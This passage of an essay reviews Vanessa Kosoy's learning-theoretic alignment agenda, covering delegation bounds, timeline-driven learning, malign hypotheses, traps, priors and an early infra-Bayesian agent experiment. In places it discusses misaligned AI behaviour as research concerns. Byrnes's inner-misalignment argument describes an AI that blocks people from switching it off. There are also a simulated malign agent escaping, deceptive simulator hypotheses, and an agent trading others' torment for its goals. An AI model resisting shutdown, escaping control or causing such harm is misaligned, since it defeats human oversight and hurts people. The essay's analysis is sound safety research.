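Kosoy's plan is to derive safety from a guarantee of performance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a guarantee of performance from one of safety. Its agent never observes its payoffs, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every way of assigning payoffs that satisfies the similarity assumption. The proof can therefore use payoffs that measure whether the agent's actions lead to the same states as the mentor's would. This shows that the agent's total loss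 of reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret. Since the catastrophe regret approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

This comparison lets the agent and the mentor act separately from the same starting point. Some earlier bounds compare them only in the states that the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent that falls into a trap does perfectly well from then on, because its actions there make no difference.

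The result covers infinitely many states, but the rates become very slow as situations get more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, an agent would ask about 53% of the time over a million steps, and it would take 10^44 steps to bring this down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues attribute the slow rates to having to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and suggest that data collected in advance could help a lot. Their agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody knows how to build one.

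They cite Kosoy's theorem as one of only two earlier regret bounds that use outside help to cope with irreversible mistakes. They write that its bound scales linearly with the number of states, but it depends on the number of hypotheses instead. More importantly, Kosoy's agent can greatly outperform its advisor, while theirs only has to match its mentor. On the other hand, their theorem doesn't require a safe mentor, though if the mentor is reckless, it guarantees only that the agent is about equally reckless.

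### Doing no worse than the user

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, which also compares the AI with the human but allows the AI to do better. It requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. Someone choosing between running such an AI and thinking further about other designs would expect to lose nothing by running it.

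Her algorithm for meeting the principle is called *timeline-driven learning*. The user works on a task and keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if the AI gives no more help. The AI watches and learns to predict what the user would do next and how the user would later judge the result. It may learn, for example, that the user tends to become more optimistic after a certain kind of action, and so should take it more often.

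The AI draws a few samples from its prediction of the user's behaviour over the next hour and carries out the one it expects the user to judge best. If it instead chose the action with the best expected judgement from all possible actions, it might choose a trap that it had mistaken for a good option. Its method is a version of *quantilization*, Jessica Taylor's idea of choosing at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

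Steven Byrnes illustrates the effect with a user who has at most a 1% chance of doing something disastrous in the next hour, such as playing Russian roulette. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that Russian roulette is an excellent idea. If the AI were free to optimize, it would choose Russian roulette every time. With five samples, it can do so only if Russian roulette appears in at least one of them, which has a probability of at most 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. In general, five samples can make any outcome at most five times as likely as it would be with the user in control.

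The AI then has to decide whether the extra risk is worth taking. Suppose the user alone would eventually succeed with probability 40%. If the AI's choice has a 5% chance of disaster, it has to raise the chance of success in the remaining 95% of cases to at least 42.1%, because 0.95 × 0.421 is 0.40. If the AI can't show that it will, it leaves the next hour to the user.

Sampling also multiplies the AI's own errors. If the user's real risk is 1% but it is 2% in the AI's model of the user, the risk with five samples is nearly 10%. Risk also grows with repetition. Over eight hours at the original figures, the worst-case risk reaches 33%, compared with 8% for the user alone. One critic worried that many rounds of mild selection would add up to ruthless optimization. Kosoy answered that the AI relies on the user's own estimates of eventual success, so it isn't free to pursue a long-term plan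 of its own.

A user of this system may sometimes enter traps, which Kosoy's 2019 advisor could never do, but the user's estimates have to be accurate. If they report a 1% risk of failure when the real risk is 10%, five samples could raise the real risk to 41%. Assuming accurate estimates still seems better than assuming a perfect record, because researchers can compare people's short-term forecasts with what happens, though it is harder to check their calibration about disasters that have never occurred.

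Kosoy suggested running the AI on encrypted data that it can process but not read, to stop it from acting by routes other than its intended output. Current methods are extremely slow.

### Acting on the user's values

A Hippocratic AI stays fairly close to what its user might have done, which could be too restrictive for a system that has to defend people against other AIs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a more ambitious proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, which puts no such limit on the AI's methods or impact. The AI would work out what the user values and pursue it more effectively than the user could. Kosoy considers an AI aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs and gathers more evidence.

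Kosoy calls the proposal informal, and nobody has proved any of its steps in full:

| Step | What it relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Determine which computations the universe is running | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Defined, but restricts what an agent can value |
| Find the agents among those computations | A numerical measure of agency | Tentatively defined, with a few basic properties proved; undefined in the physicalist setting |
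| Identify the user | The causal links between the user and the AI | Undefined |
| Infer the user's utility function | A theorem that behaviour determines it | Conjectured, but false as first stated |
| Find a policy that serves that utility function | A feasible learning algorithm | Undefined |
| Show that the AI's beliefs suit the user | The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | Conjectured informally |

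Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who reads its output while it watches them through a camera. The AI could identify this person as its user because the causal loop between them is much tighter than the one it has with anyone else. Kosoy warns against having another agent in the room. The AI infers the user's values only from their past, before it had any influence on them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

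The inference uses the measure of agency. A policy scores highly if it does well on some utility function, after a deduction for the function's complexity. The deduction excludes the function that rewards exactly what the person does, because that function takes as long to describe as the person's whole policy. In the easiest case, the agent is perfect and the observer already knows its prior. Kosoy conjectured that if such an agent is optimal for two computable utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in the long run. She later marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions may be true.

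Real users are imperfect, which creates a dilemma for the whole approach. Presumably, the AI can infer a utility function exactly only from someone who already pursues it perfectly, and nobody can improve on what that person does. With anyone else, errors in the inference might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater competence. If the AI achieves 50% more of its goal than the user would, but only 60% of what it achieves has value to the user, the user ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they would have achieved alone. Kosoy hopes that an AI with faster computation can gain more than it loses through these errors, but this is an idea for a model rather than a result.

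Physicalism in its original form also doesn't let an agent assign negative value to running a computation, so the AI would ignore a user's strong wish to prevent, say, simulations of people in pain. Kosoy thought this might matter little in practice, since the AI would have no strong reason to run such simulations. In a later review of the report, she called the restriction by far the biggest issue with the framework and mentioned a proposed solution. If the solution works, it removes the proposal's most obvious ethical defect, but most of the undefined steps remain.

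### Hypotheses that wait

Kosoy's criterion mentions the user's beliefs because an AI with the right goals can still do terrible things if it comes to believe a malign hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.001 and a malign one has 0.004. If they make the same predictions for a million steps, the agent gets no evidence favouring either one. It therefore still considers the malign hypothesis four times as likely as the true one when the malign hypothesis finally predicts a good outcome from a fatal action.

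Paul Christiano argues that a harmful hypothesis could start with more weight than the truth, because the universal prior may favour hypotheses in which someone is simulating the agent's experience. The simulators have a reason to predict accurately at first, so that the agent trusts the hypothesis, and then to change the predictions when the agent has an important decision to make. They have more reason to target an influential agent. A powerful AI might therefore take such hypotheses much more seriously than its user does, even if both start from priors of the same form, because each prior describes the world from the position of the agent that holds it.

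The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is meant to prevent this. Under the conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe end up with similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose simulators want to deceive Alice, who spends her time watching Bob. To simulate her experience, they have to simulate Bob too. A physicalist Bob counts that simulation as one of the places he might be, so he and Alice find the simulation hypothesis about equally likely. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the AI's beliefs no longer differ from the user's just because the AI is a better target for simulators.

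The simulators might succeed with a crude copy of Bob that he wouldn't recognise as himself. Kosoy doubts it, because the copy has to be good enough to fool the AI, and she suggests that the AI could also count crude copies as the user. It is less clear whether real people resemble physicalist agents, or how close an engineer could get to a person's prior. The AI could correct a moderate initial mismatch with that prior by learning if the world had no traps, but in a world with traps the mismatch might determine an irreversible action.

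Delegation alone offers some protection against malign hypotheses. The 2019 agent acts on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers implies that the advisor might take the same action. A malign hypothesis therefore can't overrule the true one, and can only make the agent ask for help more often. This works only if the agent keeps the true hypothesis. If it drops hypotheses whose probability is below 0.002, and the true one starts at 0.001, it drops the true one immediately and keeps a malign one that starts above the threshold. The theorem avoids this by assuming that all hypotheses start with equal probability, which isn't possible for an infinite class that favours simple explanations.

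### Byrnes's objection about search

Byrnes accepts that timeline-driven learning would be safe if the AI's predictions were good enough. The AI predicts what the user will do and how the user will judge it, and designers can score both predictions once the answers are known. In his terms the proposal is *outer aligned*, meaning that a system that scores well on the chosen objective does what people want. But he doubts that an algorithm capable of scoring well would have a provable regret bound.

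Suppose the user is writing about AI alignment and is about to type an original idea. To foresee where it leads, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked through its consequences. Byrnes thinks that inventing concepts at this level is a lot like learning to win a video game. The learner has to choose what to think about next, and it needs rewards for promising thoughts as well as for successful actions. Human brains learn this way, and he thinks deep networks might start to. An algorithm that only adjusts the probabilities of listed hypotheses isn't pursuing a goal, so it may well be safe, but he expects it to remain far below human ability.

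A learner that searches for better ideas has something to pursue. If it is good at planning, it may work out that it can learn more if nobody switches it off, and then find a way to stop people from doing so. This is *inner misalignment*, a difference between the objective designers score a system on and what the system is trying to achieve. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraceptives. Delegation doesn't address this, because it limits the AI to actions a human might take but doesn't make it understand the world as a human does. Byrnes suggests that an AI could instead imitate how people learn, but that would be a very different research programme.

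If such a search goes wrong, the AI's score suffers, so any proof of low regret must account for whatever keeps the search under control. Byrnes concludes that theorists won't prove a regret bound for a highly capable algorithm until they deal directly with inner misalignment. Building a prior that contains useful new concepts may be almost as hard as the entire safety problem. If so, most of the work would remain even with a method for using that prior safely.

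Kosoy replied that she is thinking about a class of desiderata, not a class of algorithms. An AI can satisfy a Bayesian regret bound without doing anything like Bayesian updating. Q-learning, for example, satisfies one without keeping a list of hypotheses. A proof of such a bound would rule out every kind of internal misbehaviour that affects the score, much as a proof in cryptography covers attacks that nobody has listed. She still uses Byrnes's failure modes to check whether her models have assumed a problem away.

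This is a good answer to the objection that her theory only applies to simple Bayesian learners. But Byrnes's main claim is that nobody will be able to prove the bound for an algorithm that invents concepts, and Q-learning with a table of values doesn't invent any. They disagree about whether such a proof exists and what it would have to contain, and the meaning of a regret bound can't settle that.

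Her next reply was that inner misalignment does appear in the Bayesian picture, as malign hypotheses in the prior. This makes the worry precise enough for a theorem to address, and the protection that delegation gives is an example. But it doesn't cover everything Byrnes has in mind. In the theorem, a hypothesis is an entry in a list and affects the world only through the agent's beliefs. A real learner has to find its hypotheses and run computations to see what they predict. The search could do harm before the agent has assigned the new hypothesis any probability.

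Kosoy agreed that advanced AI needs to direct its own thinking, and said she was trying to formalize this. Her *metacognitive agents* can act on the outside world, run any program and observe its output. They learn about computations much as they learn about their surroundings. Such an agent could work out which calculations help it plan, and perhaps improve how it learns. In this model, choosing what to think about is a decision like any other, so a regret bound could in principle cover it.

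The model relies on the approximation that running most programs does no irreversible harm. The agent can then experiment freely with computations, even in a world full of traps. But if Byrnes is right, thinking is one of the dangerous things an advanced AI does. Kosoy recognises this danger, describing an agent that is certain its computations have no side effects, simulates a malign agent, and lets it escape. She suggests that randomly varying the exact code each time might help, so that a program can't reliably exploit a particular weakness in the hardware. In her later review, she wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but had yet to be analysed in depth.

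Byrnes hasn't proved his case either. He gave his essay a low confidence level and called parts of the argument a hunch. The comparison with video games makes it plausible that inventing concepts requires search, but a search can be very good at its task without forming plans about its own off-switch, as chess programs are. Whether a search for new concepts can be confined in the same way is an open question. A regret bound for metacognitive agents would answer Byrnes only if it also included the harm their computations can do.

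## The objection that the theory is too idealized

The agenda's theorems describe agents with unlimited computing time, worlds where no mistake is permanent, or advisors who never do anything disastrous. Idealization isn't a fault in itself, since a physicist can ignore air resistance when working out how a ball falls and add it later. The objection is serious only where the theory leaves out something that nobody can add later, so each simplification has to be judged separately.

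### Planning around traps

Most regret bounds assume there are no traps. Traps also make it hard to compute a good plan. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating the plan with the highest expected reward is *NP-hard* when there are traps, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. Such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

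For example, suppose an agent has to set 50 switches on a reactor, one after another, and has 200 hypotheses about what makes the reactor safe. Under each hypothesis, the reactor melts down after the last switch is set unless at least one of three particular switches is in the position the hypothesis specifies. Each hypothesis is simple, but to be sure of avoiding a meltdown, the agent needs a combination of switch positions that meets all 200 conditions. Finding one is a standard NP-hard problem, and there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible combinations.

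The trap makes the problem difficult. If the agent could rebuild the reactor and try again, it would need at most two attempts, because only one of the 200 conditions is real. If the first setting fails, all three switches in that condition are in the wrong position, so reversing every switch corrects all three.

Accepting some risk helps only up to a point. An agent that sets the switches by coin toss meets each condition with probability 7/8, since it fails only by getting all three switches wrong. Johan Håstad proved that, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee meeting a share of the conditions larger than 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when some setting meets them all. Kosoy suggests looking for similar results about planning in general, which would show how close a fast algorithm can get to the best plan.

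This limit is permanent for any theory that has to cover every possible arrangement of traps. But NP-hardness concerns the worst arrangements. Engineers routinely solve problems like the switch problem with many thousands of variables, because chip-design problems have structure that the worst cases lack. A theory could do something similar if theorists could identify the arrangements of traps a real agent is likely to face.

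Kosoy's *expanding safety envelope* is one attempt to do this. It assumes that the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. Trying those actions may reveal others that are safe. A robot that can safely carry plastic cups could learn from them how firmly to grip, and so discover that it can also carry glasses. Kosoy would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover to be safe in this way. This comparison is fair to an agent facing the reactor, because that agent can't learn anything safely. But an agent with a rich prior can rarely be certain that a new action is safe, and Kosoy expects optimality guarantees to become intractable again if the agent takes risks.

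Delegation avoids much of the problem by relying on a human who knows where the traps are. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't address it. The critic who gave the example of the hot stove considers traps the most serious flaw in AIXI. With one prior, AIXI repeats the same action forever because it believes any other might be fatal. With another, it confidently tries everything and soon destroys itself.

### A prior nobody has written down

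The frugal universal prior has to meet four requirements:

- It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
- It includes models sophisticated enough for the real world.
- A computer can find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible time, for example one that grows like a fixed power of the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

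Learning algorithms already exist for some priors that are easy to compute with. But these priors usually don't favour simplicity, and they aren't rich enough to describe the real world.

Richness conflicts with feasible computation because a short hypothesis can have an optimal policy that nobody can compute. For example, a safe that opens when someone types in the prime factors of a given 600-digit number is easy to describe briefly, but finding the policy that opens it means factoring the number. The real world contains locks like this, because some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. A prior that includes a complete description of the safe therefore violates the requirement that computation be feasible, while a hypothesis that describes the rest of the room and allows the safe to behave in any way does not. Kosoy allows the prior to consist of infra-Bayesian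 hypotheses, which can be incomplete in this way.

Limits on how long programs may run don't solve this problem, and Kosoy suggests the reason may be that such limits have nothing to do with how programs combine their parts. She would prefer a language in which every description is tractable from the start. One candidate has two operations, one that combines parts that don't affect one another and one that nests short tasks inside longer ones. In this language, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the description's length.

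Nesting can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent has to consider. Suppose a journey has 20 stages, each with ten choices between four options. There are 4^200 possible plans, or about 10^120. If the start and end of each stage are fixed and nothing else connects the stages, the agent can plan each stage separately and consider only 20 × 4^10 plans, or about 21 million. But stages and objects in the real world usually affect one another in more ways than this. In 2023, Kosoy still listed further operations and regret bounds for the language as work to be done.

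Unlike the problem with traps, this gap may be temporary, since no known theorem rules out such a prior. Kosoy also sees a hint that general learners can have strong guarantees. Evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She thinks trained neural networks may already be learning with something like the prior she wants. Human ability is some evidence that an efficient general learner is possible, but weaker evidence that theorists can find a concise mathematical description of its prior.

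The critic is less hopeful, because an infra-Bayesian agent with very general hypotheses learns as slowly as AIXI, and its prior, like AIXI's, becomes uncomputable if the hypotheses are general enough. Allowing incomplete hypotheses might make a reasonable prior easier to construct, but the critic sees no clear sign that it will.

### The cost of a password

Even with the right prior and no traps, an agent can't quickly learn everything that is simple to describe. In the earlier example, a terminal gives a reward only for the correct password. A 20-bit password has 2^20, or about a million, possible values, so the agent needs about 524,000 tries on average. At 20 keystrokes per try, it needs more than ten million keystrokes to learn 20 bits.

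The password example rules out a regret bound that grows like a fixed power of three quantities: the length of the environment's description, the length of the run, and the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. Doubling the password's length to 40 bits roughly doubles the description and the number of steps per try, but multiplies the number of tries by a million. Doubling it again multiplies the tries by a trillion. The number of tries therefore grows faster than any fixed power of the password's length.

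The hope had some basis, because Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that regret in a bandit problem grows as the square root of the amount of information the agent has to learn. The password contains little information, but the agent learns it extremely slowly. Each wrong guess rules out one possibility in a million and so provides little more than a millionth of a bit.

No algorithm can remove this limit, so Kosoy proposes changing what the bound measures. Suppose the agent has a million hypotheses, each with a different password. Regret is then the gap between its performance and that of someone who knows the password, so all its searching counts as a loss. Now suppose the agent has a single hypothesis, that the password is random. The best policy for this hypothesis also has to search, so an agent that searches just as well has no regret, even though it behaves the same way as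 in the first case.

Regret would be meaningless if theorists treated everything the agent doesn't know as chance. They could put it all into one hypothesis, and the agent with the highest expected reward would have zero regret whether or not it learned anything. Kosoy needs a principled way to separate what the agent should learn from what is random. She borrows one from algorithmic statistics, which splits the shortest descriptions of an object into a program that contains the object's structure and an input that contains the random part. For the terminal, the program would describe how it works and the input would be the password. A law of nature would belong in the program. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that treats the two parts differently, but in 2023 this was only a proposal.

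Another approach is to consider only environments where the problem doesn't arise. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo prove results for environments in which random actions are likely to reach every state. Random typing has a one in a million chance of entering a 20-bit password correctly, so their assumption excludes the terminal. Kosoy considers this an interesting start but clearly not general enough.

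The password matters for alignment because some human preferences may be equally arbitrary. An AI that learned such preferences only by trial and error might need an impossible number of trials. But if it could ask whether each digit of the password is a 1, it would need only 20 questions. Kosoy wants the theory to establish whether an AI would get enough information to learn human values in a practical amount of time. The example suggests that the answer will depend as much on how people communicate with the AI as on how complicated their values are.

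### How pessimistic the agent has to be

An agent that judges every policy by its worst allowed case may be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a meteor might be about to hit the Earth. If it hits, a day at work is worth 0.01 and a day saying goodbye to family is worth 0.02. If it doesn't, work is worth 0.9 and goodbyes are worth 0.3. If the agent's hypothesis doesn't specify whether the meteor will hit, the worst case for either choice is that it does, so the agent spends the day saying goodbye.

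But an infra-Bayesian agent can also treat the two possibilities as separate hypotheses with prior weights. If the meteor has a weight of 0.1, going to work is worth 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.811 and saying goodbye is worth 0.272, so the agent goes to work. The meteor hardly affects the decision because the agent's choice makes so little difference if the meteor hits. How pessimistic the agent is therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer assigns probabilities to and which are left open, and the theory gives little guidance on how to choose.

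### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent in the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent represents an infinite set of distributions by storing only its corners. Updating never creates new corners, so the agent only has to revise the ones it has. With a single corner, it should behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents' results were identical in four bandit problems.

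The main experiment uses two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which, and in a safe world that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally gives −1,000. The experiment is called a trap bandit, although the agent can recover from this loss in the sense that it keeps playing with the same options.

The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves this probability open, but has an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The table shows results for agents that always choose the action that currently looks best. Regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world.

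| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it, hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate is still 64.5%.

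The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each such pull would then lose 9.6 on average compared with the other arm. A Bayesian agent that is confident the world is safe keeps pulling the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe, when it learns that the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, which is close to the observed rate.

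In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent avoided the better arm in case it was dangerous, so it never gathered the evidence that the arm was safe.

We can also use these numbers to work out how bad a prior has to be for the Bayesian to fail. Avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per round if the world is safe, and pulling it loses 9.6 per round if the world is risky, so caution is worthwhile if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. A Bayesian with a 5% prior on a risky world would have been cautious too, even though that prior would have been very wrong in the mostly risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its designer doesn't have to guess whether the probability of a risky world is above or below 4%.

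Infra-Bayesianism was invented mainly for learning when the true world is missing from the hypotheses, and the experiment doesn't test this. Every world in the test is among the Bayesian's hypotheses, and the Bayesian's only error is giving the risky ones too little weight. Low infra-Bayesian regret also doesn't require the agent's extreme caution. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, an agent with low regret would have to earn nearly 0.7 per round in safe worlds over a long enough run. To do that, it would have to test the better arm. Ruling out the danger with 95% confidence would take about 300 pulls without a catastrophe, and in a risky world those pulls would probably cause one.

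### Intervals and predictors

In another test, Aryal and colleagues tell the agent only that the first of two arms gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picks the first arm could lose 0.5.

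Each Bayesian in this test was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and some corners favour the first arm. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the difference lies in having to choose a prior at all. That is a fair point about the two theories, but the test doesn't show that the infra-Bayesian agent performs better than a sensible Bayesian.

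The paper also lists linear regret among its limitations. In the interval test, the agent could lose 0.3 in every round forever, however often the first arm gives more reward. This is less serious than it sounds, because the loss is measured against someone who knows the true probabilities. The agent's infra-Bayesian regret is zero, since no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. But anyone who cares about actual reward may reasonably find a standard that permits such losses too lenient.

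The remaining test is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and possibly $10 in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switches to doing so at that threshold. But the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

This matters because learning is central to Kosoy's case for the infra-Bayesian treatment. A reader had objected that the treatment only appears to solve Newcomb's problem, since it ignores wrong predictions by assigning them the best possible score. Kosoy replied that other versions of the mathematics don't need this device, and that the real test is whether an agent can learn to do well in such problems when it faces them repeatedly. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail at some of these problems, but she noted that they succeed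 at the original Newcomb problem. A test on that problem therefore can't show an advantage over them, even if it includes learning. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent also does well in other games with predictors, including some that require random choices. These games are more informative tests, but the method again has full information about the rewards.

The paper's title is therefore broader than its results, which cover problems where the agent's actions don't change its situation, with small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. Within those limits, the infra-Bayesian agent protects against a bad prior, but this protection substantially reduces its performance when the danger is rare. The experiments don't include a comparison with robust reinforcement learning, an older field in which agents also plan for the worst environment in a set, so we can't tell how much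 of the benefit comes from infra-Bayesianism and how much from worst-case planning in general. Still, a working agent is progress for a theory that previously existed almost entirely on paper.

### Chess players and generals

Even if a theory of ideal agents overcame all these difficulties, we could still learn little from it about real ones. The critic, who spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship, begins with an example where idealization works. The minimax algorithm plays chess perfectly by considering every possible continuation. No computer can run it for the whole game, but one can prove that it never loses to scholar's mate, a checkmate in four moves. From this we can predict, without studying a brain or a neural network, that Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero won't lose to it either.

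The critic doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be close enough to ideal agents for the theory to help. They might be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would hardly have helped British generals predict his movements. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still provide useful insights into real systems if we treat them as approximations of ideal agents. She also hopes that designers could build a system on principles they understand, which would make it fit the theory more closely than Napoleon did.

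Both examples are reasonable, but they concern different kinds of prediction. We can use minimax to predict that a strong player will avoid an obvious mistake, but not which opening Kasparov will choose. A theory of ideal agents might similarly predict that a capable AI will resist being switched off if being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals, without predicting how it will resist. Such predictions should become more reliable as systems become more capable, so the theory may be less useful for the first dangerous systems than for later ones.

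In 2023, the critic also found surprisingly few results about infra-Bayesian agents that theorists couldn't already prove about AIXI, partly because only about two people had worked on the theory for a few years. The regret bounds published since then weaken this complaint but don't remove it, because they provide neither a frugal universal prior nor a way to handle traps. The critic advised newcomers to try developing their own approach before learning Kosoy's, since there was little evidence that hers was especially promising.

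The critic's strongest objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose original form doesn't let an agent assign negative value to a computation. Such an agent would agree to simulate people in torment in exchange for an ice cream, because it values the ice cream and can't assign negative value to the torment. Kosoy answered that the available universe is probably finite, so the agent would rather use the space for something good. The critic replied that the agent could still force people into terrible labour camps if this helped it reach more of the universe later. The reply seems right, because limited space gives the agent a reason to avoid suffering only when the suffering doesn't serve its goals. The critic regards the restriction as too deeply embedded to remove without changing the whole framework. Whether the restriction proves temporary depends on the solution Kosoy has since proposed.

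### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Kosoy's general defence is that she starts with strong assumptions and gradually weakens them. The resulting theory is more likely to be on the right track if it is rich, explains things, connects with other fields or proves useful. If nobody can build such a theory, researchers will probably still have learned something from trying. When the critic raised objections based on strange possibilities in cosmology, Kosoy conceded that her answers might be completely wrong, but argued that working out the mathematics usually helps people understand such questions better than philosophical debate does.

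Kosoy's work on delegation is a good test of the method of starting with strong assumptions and then weakening them. An early design assumed that the user's most likely action is always the best one. If the user takes three actions with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the AI can identify the best one by observing which is most common, without knowing what any of them does. The 2019 theorem allows the best action to have a probability of only 10%, while a worse one has a probability of 60%. Copying the most common action would then fail, so the AI has to learn about consequences while avoiding traps. Kosoy still proved a regret bound under this weaker assumption.

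Later work has mostly replaced one assumption with another. Timeline-driven learning needs accurate estimates of risk instead of a user who never enters traps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent needs to recognise similar situations instead of having a finite list of hypotheses about the world. These changes can be worthwhile, but they don't show that the assumptions are gradually disappearing.

The method also works only for assumptions that theorists made for convenience. It can't establish the regret bound that the password example rules out, or produce a fast planner for every arrangement of traps. In those cases, theorists have to change the goal, as Kosoy has proposed.

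Combining separate relaxations is harder. The infra-Bayesian bound for tasks with several steps allows incomplete hypotheses but not permanent mistakes, while the delegation theorem allows permanent mistakes but needs a completely correct hypothesis. A real agent would need both relaxations at once, and they interfere with each other. The delegating agent acts alone only when all its remaining hypotheses imply that the advisor might take the same action. If a hypothesis leaves the advisor's behaviour completely open, the advisor might always avoid that action, so a cautious agent would have to keep asking for help. Even if the agent's hypotheses can leave most of the world open, they therefore have to be fairly definite about the human it relies on.

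## The objection that the theory says nothing about deep learning

Even if a theory of agents dropped its unrealistic assumptions, it could still fail to describe the AI systems that people build. Every leading AI system is a neural network, which developers train by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well. A critic can therefore argue that the systems that matter for safety are trained neural networks, and that none of the agenda's theorems applies to such networks, so the agenda can't make these systems safe.

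Kosoy questions the first premise. She told Petillo that nobody knows whether today's algorithms will lead to AI as generally capable as people. She also wants one theory to cover both the AI and the human whose values it learns. Both are good reasons to want a general theory, but neither makes it likely that developers will give up neural networks. If they don't, the theory must eventually connect with deep learning to be useful.

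The second premise is right about the agenda's positive results. The recent theorems that Kosoy lists concern bandits, online prediction and decisions with structured observations, and an April 2026 paper in LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index is about predicting sequences. None of these results describes a large trained network. But the negative results apply to every learner, so no network can avoid the long search for a random password or learn about a trap that gives no warning. Developers can use these limits to recognise promises that nobody can keep, though the limits don't make any system safe.

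The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the gap between the theorems and neural networks will remain. Kosoy hopes someone will close it with a theory of deep learning that she can combine with her own, and she has some idea of what that theory would have to provide.

### The prior nobody knows

Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including one that uses deep learning, has vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior, but nobody can yet describe that prior for deep learning. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she mentions one lead, a proof by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks can learn whatever certain smaller networks can express.

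The claim would be empty without the word "natural", because any algorithm has zero regret under some prior. An agent that always pulls the left lever has zero regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the left lever being better, and every agent has zero regret in a world where all actions are equally good. The claim becomes informative only when somebody describes the prior without referring to the algorithm.

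*Things Bayes Can't Do* (Ryabko, 2016) proves that for some collections of predictors, one method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, while the regret of every Bayesian with a prior over the collection grows in proportion to it. This can't happen if the error of some predictor in the collection vanishes in the long run. Kosoy's claim is therefore safest in the realizable case, but real networks face the non-realizable case, where an ordinary prior may not correctly describe a good learner.

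It is easier to see how a prior could arise in a network that nobody designed to have one. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) studies a Bayesian predictor that spreads its prior almost evenly over a huge class of hypotheses and averages their predictions. Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

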